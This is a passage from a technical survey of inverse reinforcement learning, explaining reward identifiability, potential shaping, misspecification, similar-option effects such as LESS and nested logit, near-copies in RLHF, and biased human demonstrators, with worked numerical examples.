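The other ambiguity arises only when choices have later consequences. Suppose a woman is going home from her office. The direct road takes 12 minutes. She can also go to the square in 4 minutes and take either a 6-minute or an 8-minute road home from there. Each minute has a reward of −1, β is 1, and the observer values each step as though she will choose perfectly afterwards. At the office, going to the square is worth −10 and the direct road −12. At the square, the two roads are worth −6 and −8. The options differ by 2 in both places, so she takes the better one 88% of the time at each.

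The table shows her true rewards beside two other reward functions that produce exactly the same choices.

| Step | Minutes | Bonus at the square | Immediate tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office to home, direct | −12 | −12 | −2 |
| Office to square | −4 | +1 | 0 |
| Square to home, shorter road | −6 | −11 | 0 |
| Square to home, longer road | −8 | −13 | −2 |

In the second column of rewards, she gains 5 on reaching the square and loses 5 on leaving it. Going through the square is still worth 1 − 11 = −10, and both roads out of it are worth 5 less. In the last column, she doesn't care about minutes and just likes certain streets.

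Researchers call this kind of change potential shaping. The observer picks any number Φ for each place, called its potential, and adds γΦ(next place) − Φ(current place) to the reward for each step. The discount factor γ is the weight given to a reward that comes one step later, and it is 1 in this example. Along any route the additions cancel except at the two ends, so every action at a given place changes in value by the same amount, −Φ(current place). These potentials are the numbers missing from Rawat and Rust's count.

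The potentials matter when the town changes. Suppose the city diverts the street to the square so that it leads to the station, 9 minutes from home. An observer who has learned −4 for that street then values it at −13 and predicts that the woman will take it 27% of the time. An observer who has learned +1 values it at −8 and predicts 98%. No record of her earlier walks could show which observer is right.

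Random outcomes create a further ambiguity. Suppose a bus drops its passengers at the market or the station with equal probability. A passenger who values both destinations at −4 behaves just like one who values the market at −1 and the station at −7, because the average is the same. If the bus starts going only to the station, the two passengers will behave differently from each other.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that this list is complete when the observer knows both β and the discount factor, and knows how actions lead to new states. Two reward functions then give the same Boltzmann-rational policy exactly when potential shaping and this reshuffling of reward among chance outcomes turn one into the other. This also holds if the agent expects its own later choices to be noisy.

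An agent that never makes mistakes reveals much less. If the woman always took the shorter road from the square, the observer would learn that it was better but not whether it saved 2 minutes or 200. With a Boltzmann-rational agent, the observer can infer the size of that difference from the agent's mistakes. For the same reason, noisy comparisons can be more informative than perfect ones, as Skalse and colleagues found. If a person compares every possible fragment of behaviour, including single steps against doing nothing, and errs exactly as the Boltzmann rule predicts with a known β, the comparisons identify the reward of every step that can occur. Error-free comparisons cannot determine even the scale of the reward. The advantage of noisy comparisons depends on the errors taking exactly the assumed form.

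### What it takes to pin down the reward

An observer who doesn't know the discount factor can't tell whether the woman plans her whole journey or thinks only about the next street. The "immediate tastes" column fits her behaviour under any discount factor, because the best continuation is always worth zero. Economists often assume a value. Rawat and Rust report that the data can sometimes reveal the discount factor, but only if the observer restricts the reward and assumes that people have correct beliefs about the consequences of their actions. Knowing the discount factor removes one unknown, but her choices still don't determine the potentials.

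An anchor action, which is an action in each state whose reward the observer already knows, removes them. Suppose the observer knows that the reward is −12 for the direct road and −8 for the longer road from the square. The woman's choices at the square show that the shorter road is better by 2, so its reward is −6, and being at the square is worth −6. Her choices at the office show that going to the square is worth 2 more than taking the direct road, or −10, so the reward for the street must be −4. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the same procedure works in general when later choices are noisy.

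If the observer wrongly believes that the longer road costs 13, the same steps produce the "bonus at the square" column, which fits the data perfectly. Kang describes the anchor as a normalisation and not a restriction, since it never prevents the model from fitting. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", since a wrong anchor can spoil predictions about a changed environment. Both descriptions are accurate, and the observer can't tell from the data that the anchor is wrong. The assumption is safest where something outside the data fixes a payoff. In a study of serialised fiction by Lee and colleagues (2026), described by Rawat and Rust, the anchor is to stop reading, and the researchers could credibly set its reward at zero, but a walker has no obvious equivalent option.

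The linear value assumption can also remove the ambiguity. If reward is a single weight times minutes, the other two columns are impossible, since no weight turns 4 minutes into +1 and 6 minutes into −11. A short list of features therefore makes the reward easier to identify and to estimate, provided that the demonstrations separate the features. However, it also rules out the possibility that the woman really does enjoy the square. Giving every road segment its own weight, as the most accurate Google Maps models did, brings the ambiguity back. Adding 5 to every segment that enters a junction and subtracting 5 from every segment that leaves it doesn't change the comparison between any two routes with the same start and end, as long as neither point is at that junction.

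The observer can also watch the same agent in several environments. A few weeks of walks after the diversion would show whether the woman takes the street 27% or 98% of the time. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues (2021) that two environments are enough to identify the reward up to a constant if the consequences of actions differ enough between them. The agent must want the same things in both environments and understand how the second one works. The observer also needs a second environment, which an economist studying a national tax may not have. Skalse and colleagues suggest that combining different kinds of data from a single environment usually helps less, because most kinds have similar ambiguities.

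### When the choice rule is slightly wrong

Real agents are at best approximately Boltzmann-rational. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which departures from the model an observer with unlimited data can tolerate. The stricter of their two standards requires the inferred reward to rank every policy in the same order as the true reward, while the more lenient one requires only that the two rewards agree about which policies are best.

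The Boltzmann model tolerates only a wrong β by the strict standard, but by the lenient standard it tolerates any agent that gives every action some probability and makes the best action the most likely in every state. The walker who picks the better route on nine evenings out of ten and tosses a coin on the tenth meets the lenient standard. The observer will correctly infer which routes she prefers but misjudge how strongly. A model that assumes perfect choice tolerates no errors, even by the lenient standard. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates both results for the Boltzmann model and adds that many reasonable algorithms should also handle actions that the agent never takes.

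The lenient condition is easy to break. In the earlier example of three equally good routes from A to B, suppose the direct road costs 2.9 instead of 3, which makes it the best. A driver who chooses noisily among whole routes still heads for the fork 64% of the time, because both other routes pass through it. An observer who assumes that drivers value each turn by the best route after it will conclude that heading for the fork is better than taking the direct road. The two conventions recommended almost equally accurate routes on Google Maps, but they can lead to opposite conclusions about what a driver wants. People whose biases make them favour a worse option also break the condition.

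The observer must also get the environment right. If a driver avoids a bridge because she wrongly thinks it is closed, an observer who assumes she knows it is open will infer that she dislikes bridges. An incorrect discount factor also leads to wrong inferences. Suppose someone is indifferent between a reward of 9 today and a reward of 10 tomorrow, because her discount factor is 0.9. An observer who assumes 0.5 will infer that tomorrow's reward is worth 18. An assistant that uses this figure with the correct discount factor will value waiting at 16.2 and always tell her to wait, although she doesn't mind either way.

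Skalse and Abate proved that nearly all behavioural models fail even the lenient test when the discount factor or the assumed effects of actions are wrong. They found the discount factor result surprising, since researchers often choose its value somewhat arbitrarily. But the theorem requires exactly the same best policies, and they expect an almost correct discount factor to give similar ones, though they did not analyse how similar. The failure may also disappear if the observer can rule out enough of the possible rewards.

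### People who change their minds

A fixed discount factor implies that people don't change their plans merely because time passes. Psychologists and economists have found that people often do change them, and that hyperbolic discounting describes their choices better. Under this rule, a reward t steps away counts for 1/(1 + kt) of its value, where k measures impatience.

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of a gym membership. Buying the membership has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step has a reward of −16, and enjoying the benefits a step later has a reward of 30. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 at the start, so joining looks better than going home, which is worth 0. Once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so going home looks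 better.

The person's choice depends on how they deal with this conflict. A resolute person sticks to the original plan and exercises. A naive person joins, expecting to exercise, and then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees this and never joins. Skalse and Abate built a Boltzmann-rational version of each, so an observer needs to know the type of agent as well as the discounting rule.

For the naive and sophisticated versions, they proved that the policy determines the reward up to a suitably modified form of potential shaping. This ambiguity is more harmful than the ordinary kind. A naive person with k = 1 behaves identically under the rewards in both columns of the next table.

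| Step | Original reward | Alternative reward |
|---|---|---|
| Go home without joining | 0 | 0 |
| Buy the membership | −1 | 19 |
| Exercise | −16 | −56 |
| Go home from the gym | 0 | −40 |
| Enjoy the benefits | 30 | 30 |

Under the alternative reward, joining is still worth 19 − 28 + 10 = 1 at the start, and going home from the gym is still worth 1 more than exercising. Suppose a coach advises this person by counting all rewards equally, whenever they come. The coach should recommend joining and exercising under the original reward, where the full plan totals 13, but staying at home under the alternative, where it totals −7.

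The alternative adds a gain of 20 on joining and a loss of 40 at the gym. These cancel for someone who values the next step half as much as the current one, but not for the coach. Skalse and Abate showed that a version of this problem arises in almost every environment where episodes eventually end, whenever the agent and the person using the inferred reward weigh the next step differently. In such cases, even an observer with the right model and unlimited data can't tell from behaviour alone what would be best for the agent by a more patient standard.

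### Preferences or mistakes

So far the observer has assumed a particular choice rule. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, considered an observer who knows neither the agent's reward function nor its planner, their term for how the agent turns that function into behaviour.

With a suitable planner, any reward function is compatible with any behaviour. For example, a woman who takes the shorter road home every evening may want to get home quickly and plan well. She may instead want to be out as long as possible and plan so badly that she always does the opposite. Or she may want nothing and act from habit. Watching her in other towns doesn't help, because each explanation can be extended to whatever she does there.

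Preferring the simplest explanation does not identify the agent's reward, because explanations with different rewards can be almost equally simple. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Running a planner on its reward function produces the agent's policy, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. The habit explanation comes very close to this minimum. Its planner is the program for the policy plus an instruction to ignore the reward, and its reward is always zero. Another explanation of about the same length combines a perfectly rational planner with a reward of 1 for doing whatever the policy does. A third, only slightly longer, reverses the sign of that reward and has the planner minimise it.

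An observer who prefers short programs therefore can't favour the true explanation over these by more than a fixed amount, however much behaviour they see. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that the true explanation of human behaviour is probably longer, because it has to separate mistakes from preferences, which takes information the policy doesn't contain.

The theorem doesn't specify the size of the fixed amount, which depends on the programming language. If each extra bit halves an explanation's prior probability, an explanation that is only ten bits shorter than another is about a thousand times as likely a priori. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the informal argument. That argument seems plausible for people, whose mistakes are varied and hard to describe, but less plausible for a simple program with a known bug.

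Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs simple normative assumptions about what counts as a mistake or a preference. The Boltzmann model already includes one, because a positive β means the agent is more likely to choose better options. This rules out the woman who always defeats her own purposes and the one who wants nothing, since she would choose at random. It doesn't rule out a reward for doing exactly what the woman does, which is essentially the "immediate tastes" column. Excluding that requires an anchor, a short list of features or a second environment.

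Evidence from tasks with known goals can also help. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Anderson and colleagues (2025) of professional tennis players' serves. The researchers could reasonably assume that servers want to win the game, so they used the direction of each serve to infer what the players believed about their chances. Similarly, an observer could learn what mistakes someone makes when the goal is obvious and then allow for them when it isn't. This works only if the person makes similar mistakes in both settings.

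People can also say that they took a wrong turn. Their words are behaviour too, so treating them as evidence requires assuming that people usually report their intentions honestly, a modest assumption that people routinely make about each other. The theorem is a serious obstacle for a system meant to learn human values from behaviour without any such assumptions, but much less of one for an observer who makes a few and can check some of them.

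### Predictions that survive

An observer who only wants to predict choices in the same environment can ignore potential shaping, because every candidate reward predicts the same choices there. Rawat and Rust cite results by Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021) and van der Laan and colleagues (2026) showing that data can also determine some counterfactual predictions, about choices in a changed environment, without determining the reward.

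The table illustrates the difference using the walk home. It gives the predicted share of trips on which the woman sets off along the street that originally led to the square.

| Change to the town | "Minutes" reward | "Bonus at the square" reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 88% |
| Direct road takes one minute longer | 95% | 95% |
| Shorter road from the square closes | 50% | 50% |
| Reward for the street to the square is halved | 98% | 82% |
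| Street leads to the station instead | 27% | 98% |

Adding a known penalty or closing a road doesn't change what the remaining actions lead to, so the shaping bonus still cancels out. Zhao and Liang's simulated road closure in Shanghai was this kind of change, so potential shaping alone would not make its predictions ambiguous. But the effect of halving a reward depends on the reward's absolute level, which the data don't determine. Diverting a street changes where an action leads, so the bonus no longer cancels out. A new road raises a similar problem because nobody has chosen it yet, so its reward has to be estimated from its features.

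When candidate rewards disagree, the disagreement may still be too small to matter. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing the action with the smallest worst-case loss across all rewards that fit the data. Suppose the "minutes" and "bonus at the square" rewards were the only candidates, and a navigation app had to recommend a route after the diversion. If it recommended the street to the station, the woman would lose 1 if the "minutes" reward were correct and nothing otherwise. If it recommended the direct road, she would lose 4 if the "bonus" reward were correct. The app should therefore recommend the street, which limits her loss from the ambiguity to at most 1. Most existing methods instead pick one reward that fits the data and treat it as the true one.

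An observer who knows exactly what an agent wants may still be unable to predict what it will do in a new environment, because its choices also depend on its beliefs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies an AI system that chooses whatever it expects to give the highest utility. The observer can measure this utility, and the system correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in its original environment. But the observer doesn't know the system's model of cause and effect, which determines what it expects in new environments.

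In the main example, a medical system chooses between two treatments. Blood pressure is naturally at a certain level in 40% of patients. Treatment 1 works for all of these patients and treatment 0 for half of them. The hospital then gives everyone a second drug that holds their blood pressure at that level. The data don't show how the other 60% will respond, so the system's estimate of the overall success rate could be anywhere from 40% to 100% for treatment 1 and from 20% to 80% for treatment 0. Its estimate for treatment 1 could therefore be up to 80 percentage points higher than its estimate for treatment 0 or up to 40 points lower, so the observer can't rule out either choice.

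If 90% of patients had naturally been at that level, with the same success rates among them, treatment 1 would succeed in at least 90% of all patients and treatment 0 in at most 55%. The observer could then be sure that the system would not choose treatment 0. A Boltzmann-rational system would still choose it occasionally, but because the expected utilities differ by at least 0.35, it would do so at most 3% of the time at β = 10.

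Bellot and colleagues prove that their bounds for this kind of change are the tightest that the data allow. Observing the system in more environments narrows them. If the system learns that something about blood pressure will change but not how, the observer can't rule out any decision. The bounds also widen if the system pursues something that merely correlates with the utility the observer measures. Suppose, in the original example, that a patient who is healthy by the observer's measure has at least a 90% chance of being healthy by the system's. Treatment 1 could then seem up to 64 points worse to the system, instead of 40. If there is no known relationship between the two measures, past behaviour places no limit on what the system might prefer in the new environment.

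## Similar options: the red bus, the blue bus and the robot arm

In the earlier taxi example, the path-based model predicted that two thirds of drivers would go to the fork, because two of the three equally good routes passed through it. That share is too high if drivers think of those two routes as one. A Boltzmann rule applied to whole routes can't allow for this, because it gives each route a separate share, however similar the routes are.

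### Adding an option to the menu

The Boltzmann rule behaves this way because it satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, the property behind Luce's choice axiom. Under this property, the odds between two options are the same on every menu that includes both. In the Boltzmann rule, these odds depend only on β and the two options' values, so a new option takes probability from all the existing ones in proportion to their shares.

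The economist Gérard Debreu objected in 1960 that people don't choose like this when options are nearly the same. His example used a recording of a Debussy quartet and two recordings of the same Beethoven symphony under different conductors, but the objection became known as the red-bus blue-bus example, as *Debreu's choice model* recounts.

Bierlaire's lecture slides, *Nested logit*, work through the version with buses. A car and a bus take equally long, and value depends only on travel time, so travellers choose each half the time. The city then paints some of its buses red and the rest blue, and the modeller lists the two colours as separate options. All three options have the same value, so each gets one third. The model therefore predicts that repainting the buses raises their combined share from a half to two thirds. If travellers don't care about colour, the car should keep its half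 and each bus colour should get a quarter.

The values in this example are correct, so the error comes from the choice rule, and changing the values wouldn't fix it. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, imagine a traveller who, offered one bus and a train, takes the bus 60% of the time. Offered the train and buses in three colours, the traveller takes the train 40% of the time and each bus 20%. Under a Boltzmann rule, a bus must be worth more than the train to fit the first menu and less to fit the second. Even a better feature list or a neural network couldn't fit both menus while giving each option one fixed value.

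### Many copies of one movement

A robot that watches someone reach past a laptop for a cup has to assume a list of movements the person could have made instead. Arms move continuously, so any such list contains groups of nearly identical movements. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, point out that these groups also vary in size. For instance, a path that squeezes between two obstacles has few similar alternatives.

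Suppose the person is indifferent between passing the laptop on the left and on the right, and does each half the time. The robot's list contains one path on the left and two nearly identical paths on the right. It estimates w, the extra value the person places on the right side. With β = 1, the Boltzmann rule gives the left path a probability of 1/(1 + 2exp(w)), which equals one half when w = −0.69. The robot concludes that the person dislikes the right side. If its list had 10 paths on the left and 90 on the right, it would infer a much stronger dislike, w = −2.2, from the same behaviour.

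The same effect makes the robot learn too little from a demonstration in a crowded region and too much from one in a sparse region. Any goal that makes a crowded path attractive also makes its many neighbours attractive, and they take most of the probability. In one simulation, Bobu and colleagues found that two demonstrations had almost no effect on Boltzmann inference because they lay in a slightly more crowded region than the others. The inferred goal happened to be right, but if the other demonstrations had been in the more crowded region, a wrong goal would have received just as high a probability.

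### Weighing each path by its neighbours

Bobu and colleagues' model, LESS (short for "Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections"), divides each option's exponential by a measure of how crowded its surroundings are:

P(a) = [exp(βV(a)) / D(a)] / Σ [exp(βV(b)) / D(b)].

Here D(a) is the sum of the similarities between option a and every option on the list, including a itself. The similarity between a and b is exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between their features. The similarity is 1 for identical features and falls towards 0 as the features move apart. The width σ determines how quickly it falls.

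Suppose the only feature is sideways position. The left path passes 20 cm to the left of the laptop's centre, and the other two pass 20 cm and 22 cm to the right. All three have the same value, and σ is 4 cm. The two paths on the right are 2 cm apart, so their similarity is exp(−4/32), or 0.88, while the left path's similarity to either is practically zero. D is therefore 1 for the left path and 1.88 for each of the others. Dividing 1 by each D gives 1, 0.53 and 0.53, and rescaling these to sum to 1 gives probabilities of 48%, 26% and 26%. A robot using this rule would infer a w of −0.06 from the indifferent person, instead of −0.69.

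| Model | Left path | Right path at 20 cm | Right path at 22 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| LESS, σ = 1 cm | 36% | 32% | 32% |
| LESS, σ = 4 cm | 48% | 26% | 26% |
| LESS, σ = 40 cm | 37% | 31% | 32% |

The prediction moves back towards the Boltzmann rule when σ is very small, because every path then looks unique, and when σ is very large, because all paths then look alike. Bobu and colleagues choose σ automatically, based on how a sample of trajectories is spread out in feature space.

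### Paths on a grid and a mug of coffee

To test the model on people, Bobu and colleagues recruited 80 participants online and asked them to pick a path across a grid with an obstacle in the middle. They excluded three who failed an attention check. The control group of 40 saw two equally short paths, one on each side of the obstacle, and 47.5% chose the left one. The other 37 saw two more paths on the right, with the same length and number of turns, and 41% of them went left. From the control group's choices, the Boltzmann rule predicted 23%, while LESS, treating the three paths on the right as full copies of one another, predicted 47.5%.

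Bobu and colleagues report that the result differs significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS prediction. In their test, though, they treat the control group's 47.5% as exact, although it comes from only 40 people. If we allow for chance in both groups, the result is about 1.8 standard errors from the Boltzmann prediction, just short of the usual threshold for significance. The study therefore favours LESS, but not decisively. It also doesn't test the similarity formula, since the researchers set the amount of crowding by hand.

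Bobu and colleagues simulated a person showing a robot how to cross a grid while staying close to or far from two objects. For each of eight sets of preferences, they generated 150 sets of demonstrations with LESS and another 150 with the Boltzmann rule, then ran both kinds of inference on all of them. Each kind of inference recovered the preferences significantly better when the demonstrations came from its own rule. The case for using LESS on real people therefore still depends on the small user study.

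In the last experiment, 12 people moved a seven-jointed robot arm by hand to show it how to carry a coffee mug. They did this three times, once keeping the mug close to the table, once keeping it away from a laptop, and once keeping it away from their own bodies. Nobody can list every movement such an arm could make, so the robot compared each demonstration with a sample of between 10 and 1,000 trajectories. Bobu and colleagues drew ten samples of each size and measured how much the robot's conclusions varied between samples.

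On the laptop task, LESS gave more consistent conclusions with samples of up to 100 trajectories, and the two models did about equally well with 300 or more. LESS had a similar advantage on the table task, but the third task showed no clear pattern. When the robot learned from all 12 people's demonstrations at once, the Boltzmann rule was more consistent. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a few demonstrations in sparse regions dominated its conclusions, whichever sample it used. If so, its consistency doesn't show that it was accurate. The researchers couldn't check accuracy because they didn't know what the participants wanted.

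### What counts as similar

LESS needs a distance between options, so it uses the features to measure similarity as well as to compute the weighted sum. Suppose the robot in the grid study had recorded only the length of each path. All four good paths would have had identical features and equal values of D, and LESS would have made the same prediction as the Boltzmann rule. To make a better prediction, LESS needs a feature for which side of the obstacle each path is on, even if nobody prefers either side. Leaving a feature out of the similarity measure can therefore make the choice rule's predictions worse, even when its weight is zero and leaving it out of the weighted sum does no harm.

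Bobu and colleagues tested this by simulating people whose sense of similarity included a path's average position on the grid, which the robot didn't record. LESS still recovered their preferences better than the Boltzmann rule did. The researchers warn that LESS might not do better if the missing feature made every option look distinct to the person, who would then choose much as the Boltzmann rule predicts.

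Gul and colleagues argue that what counts as a duplicate depends on the person, so an observer must infer it from the person's choices. To a traveller who cares about colour, a red bus and a blue bus aren't duplicates, even if they are mechanically alike. By their definition, two options are duplicates if swapping one for the other never changes the probability of choosing anything else. An economist with records of choices from many menus might be able to check this, but a robot that has seen one demonstration can't, so it has to assume a similarity measure before it can infer what the person wants.

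Another approach is to shorten the list of options. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that someone crossing a city chooses among familiar methods, such as walking or taking a taxi, rather than among all the routes they could physically take. Their model applies the Boltzmann rule to these learned skills as well as to single steps. It predicted the goals of people playing Wikispeedia, a game of navigating between Wikipedia pages, considerably better than a model with single steps alone. But the observer has to know or infer which skills the person has, which may be no easier than choosing a similarity measure.

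### Nested logit

Economists' older answer, nested logit, sorts similar options into groups called nests. The traveller first chooses between car and bus, then between red and blue. The Boltzmann rule governs both choices, but with a higher rationality parameter, β′, inside the nest. The value of the nest is

V(bus) = (1/β′) log[exp(β′V(red)) + exp(β′V(blue))].

When the two buses have the same value, the pair is worth that value plus (log 2)/β′, a bonus for having two buses to choose from. If the car is worth the same as each bus, its probability is 1/(1 + 2^r), where r = β/β′. The bonus is largest at r = 1, where the car's probability is one third, as under the ordinary Boltzmann rule. The probability rises to 41% at r = 0.5 and approaches one half as r approaches zero.

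In random-utility terms, the ordinary rule assumes that the hidden reasons for liking each option are independent. Bierlaire notes that this is implausible for the two buses, which share fares, frequency and comfort. Nested logit allows the hidden reasons for liking options in the same nest to be correlated, with a correlation of 1 − r².

The modeller estimates r from people's choices, so the choices can be used to measure how closely the options in a nest compete. Bierlaire's example uses 2,544 choices among non-stop flights, one-stop flights with a single airline and one-stop flights with two airlines. With the one-stop flights in a nest, the estimate of r is 0.55, which implies a correlation of 0.70. Adding this one parameter raises the log-likelihood by 21, enough to clearly reject the ordinary rule. LESS, by contrast, calculates the strength of competition from distances between features.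 In the grid study, nested logit with r = 0.26 would have matched the 41% exactly, but almost any model with a free parameter could match a single percentage.

But the modeller must define the nests in advance and put each option in exactly one. This is easy for buses but not for arm movements, which vary continuously. Nests also fail when options overlap in different ways. In another of Gul and colleagues' examples, one airline flies to two destinations, and two rivals each fly to a different one of them. The first airline resembles both rivals, which don't resemble each other. Gul and colleagues' model, the attribute rule, handles this by having the traveller choose a destination first and then an airline that flies there. LESS adapts that rule to continuous features.

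### Near-copies of a language model's answers

Near-copies also matter in RLHF, because a language model can express the same answer in many ways. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether the physicist Robert Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 gave short answers and GPT-4 gave more informative ones, which a large majority of annotators preferred. When each query contained one answer from each model, the fitted reward was higher for GPT-4's answers, as it should be. But it was higher for GPT-3.5's when each query contained one GPT-3.5 answer and three from GPT-4, even though the annotators' preferences were the same.

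The three GPT-4 answers split the majority's votes. If 70% of annotators want an informative answer and pick one of the three at random, each gets 23% of the choices, while the short answer gets 30%. A Boltzmann rule fits these shares only if the short answer has a higher value than each of the others. With three near-copies, the short answer gets the highest value whenever the majority is smaller than 75%.

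Xu and colleagues consider the flaw mild in the usual form of RLHF, which compares answers in pairs. But near-copies can still distort the ranking when annotators disagree. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that the standard method then ranks answers by their average win rate against everything in the dataset, so an answer's rank depends on which other answers are included.

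Suppose we compare three descriptions of Paris, one about romance, one about food and one about art. Romance beats food 80% of the time, art beats food 55% of the time, and art beats romance 60% of the time. The average win rate against the other two is 60% for romance and 57.5% for art, so romance ranks first. If we add a near-copy of the romance description, art gains another opponent that it beats about 60% of the time, while romance gains one that it beats only about half the time. Art now averages 58% and romance 57%, so art ranks first.

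Procaccia and colleagues propose a fix that resembles LESS. They weight each answer by the share of all possible answers that are closer to it than to any other answer in the dataset, so near-copies split a single share. If every annotator values similar answers similarly and the dataset reflects the true win rates, they prove that adding a close enough copy changes the fitted rewards by an arbitrarily small amount.

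In a case study, they had the language model GPT-4o mini write descriptions of Paris and play three types of annotator with different tastes. Adding near-copies changed the topic with the highest average reward under the standard method from romance to art, but barely changed the rewards from the weighted method. They designed the case to expose the problem, so it doesn't show how often near-copies distort real training data. Their method needs a measure of distance between answers, which they calculated from another model's numerical representations of the text. Two answers that are close by this measure might still differ in a way that matters to the annotators, such as one wrong date.

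## People with systematic biases, read as if they were merely noisy

Even an observer with the right list of options can go wrong if a person's mistakes follow a pattern. Under the Boltzmann rule, mistakes are random and independent of one another, and they become exponentially rarer as they lose more reward. Someone who never looks beyond the next few steps makes the same mistake whenever the same situation comes up, and may make a serious mistake as regularly as a minor one. An observer who expects only random mistakes will take that regularity for a preference.

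### A short-sighted agent on the ice

This problem is hard to measure in real people because nobody knows for certain what they want. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, therefore simulated agents with known rewards and known biases. They started from the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state as the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. Each bias changes one part of the equation. A short-sighted agent counts only the next few steps or discounts later rewards too steeply. An optimist inflates the probability of good outcomes. Other agents overestimate their control over chance events, weigh losses more heavily than gains, or care about the best moment of an experience instead of its total.

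In one test, an agent crosses a five-by-five grid of ice with holes to avoid and two rewards, one at the top and one at the bottom. An agent that plans at most four steps ahead goes to the bottom reward because the top one is too far away for it to plan for. A Boltzmann-rational agent would take this path only if the bottom reward were not much smaller than the top one. An observer who assumes the Boltzmann model will conclude that the agent has no strong preference for the top reward, even though the agent would have taken the same path however much it preferred that reward.

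A simplified version shows how large this mistake can be. Suppose each reward is a whole number from 0 to 4, all 25 combinations are equally likely, and the agent never slips or discounts. The near reward is actually 1 and the far reward is 4. The short-sighted agent always goes to the near reward if it is worth more than 0, and half the time if it is worth 0. The table gives the probability the observer assigns to the true combination after seeing the agent go to the near reward once.

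| Observer's model of the agent | Probability of the true rewards |
|---|---|
| No inference, prior only | 4% |
| Short-sighted | 4.4% |
| Boltzmann, β = 0.1 | 3.4% |
| Boltzmann, β = 1 | 0.4% |
| Boltzmann, β = 10 | Less than 1 in 100 trillion |

An observer with the correct model learns only a little from the evidence, but a Boltzmann observer with any positive β does worse than one that ignores it. Repetition makes the error worse, because the Boltzmann observer treats a second identical walk as independent evidence for the wrong conclusion.

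Chan and colleagues found the same thing in 20 randomly generated environments and a driving simulation. They inferred each agent's reward once with the correct model of its bias and once with a Boltzmann model at β = 10. The wrong model made the inference so much worse that the differences between the biases hardly mattered, and sometimes the observer would have done better to keep the prior. Judging by the table, part of this effect may come from the high β rather than the Boltzmann model itself.

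An observer can improve on the Boltzmann model even with an imperfect model of the person's bias. In many cases, knowing the type of bias but not its strength was enough. Even confusing two kinds of short-sightedness, a limited planning horizon and steep discounting, gave better results than assuming random noise.

### When a bias reveals more than rationality

A correctly modelled bias can make behaviour more informative. In the same icy grid, a fully rational agent detours around a hole to reach a reward worth 4, whether the smaller reward is worth 1 or nothing. An agent that plans only five steps ahead goes for the smaller reward if it is worth 1 but not if it is worth nothing. An observer can therefore tell the two cases apart from the biased agent's path, but not from the rational agent's.

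The driving simulation gave a similar result. The observer had to work out which of four reward functions a driver had. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars under all four, so the observer learned almost nothing. Drivers who planned three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and otherwise merged. Watching them removed about half of the observer's uncertainty.

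In the random environments, every bias except loss aversion had some strength at which an observer with enough data learned more from the biased agent than from a rational one. Many other strengths made inference worse. Chan and colleagues also proved that in some extreme cases a rational agent's policy reveals nothing about its reward, while a Boltzmann-rational agent's policy reveals everything. The Boltzmann-rational agent's mistakes are informative for the same reason as those of the woman walking home, whose occasional wrong turns showed how much she valued the right one.

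They even suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot. Exploiting a bias this way requires a precise model of it, though a rough one may be enough to improve on the Boltzmann model.

### Fitting β to the person

A simpler response is to keep the Boltzmann model and choose β more carefully. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, first give a person calibration tasks with a known reward. They find the β that makes the person's choices on those tasks most probable, then use that β to infer unknown rewards.

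Overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it, which mostly makes the observer learn too slowly. If a person's choice is worse than the best option by Δ under the true reward, the Boltzmann model gives that choice a probability of at most exp(−βΔ). The true reward therefore becomes exponentially less plausible as the assumed β rises, and the observer becomes more confident in some other reward that makes the mistake look sensible.

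Ghosal and colleagues go further and argue that if the person never errs, the true reward is a best fit at any β. Their proof doesn't account for the denominator of the Boltzmann rule. Suppose someone always takes a route that is one minute shorter. At a low β, a reward that makes the route ten minutes better would fit these choices more closely than the true reward. Underestimating β can therefore exaggerate the inferred preference, though in a case like this it doesn't reverse the preference.

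The experiments used simulated people who moved around a grid of coloured cells, with a reward that was a weighted sum of colour features. Each person gave five pieces of feedback on each of four calibration rewards. When the people really were Boltzmann-rational but very noisy, the fitted β did much better than a default of 1, and about as well as the true β.

Fitting β helped when people were short-sighted or cared mostly about the best moment, but not when they were optimistic. Even when it helped, an observer who knew the exact bias often did much better.

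A fitted β is useful only if it carries over from the calibration tasks to new ones. The best β for a short-sighted person was about the same whatever the reward, but for an optimist it varied from one reward to another. Two other problems remain whatever the value of β. When people were extremely optimistic or pessimistic, no reward made the Boltzmann model fit their behaviour well. The model fitted extremely short-sighted people well with almost any reward, so the fit didn't show which reward was the true one.

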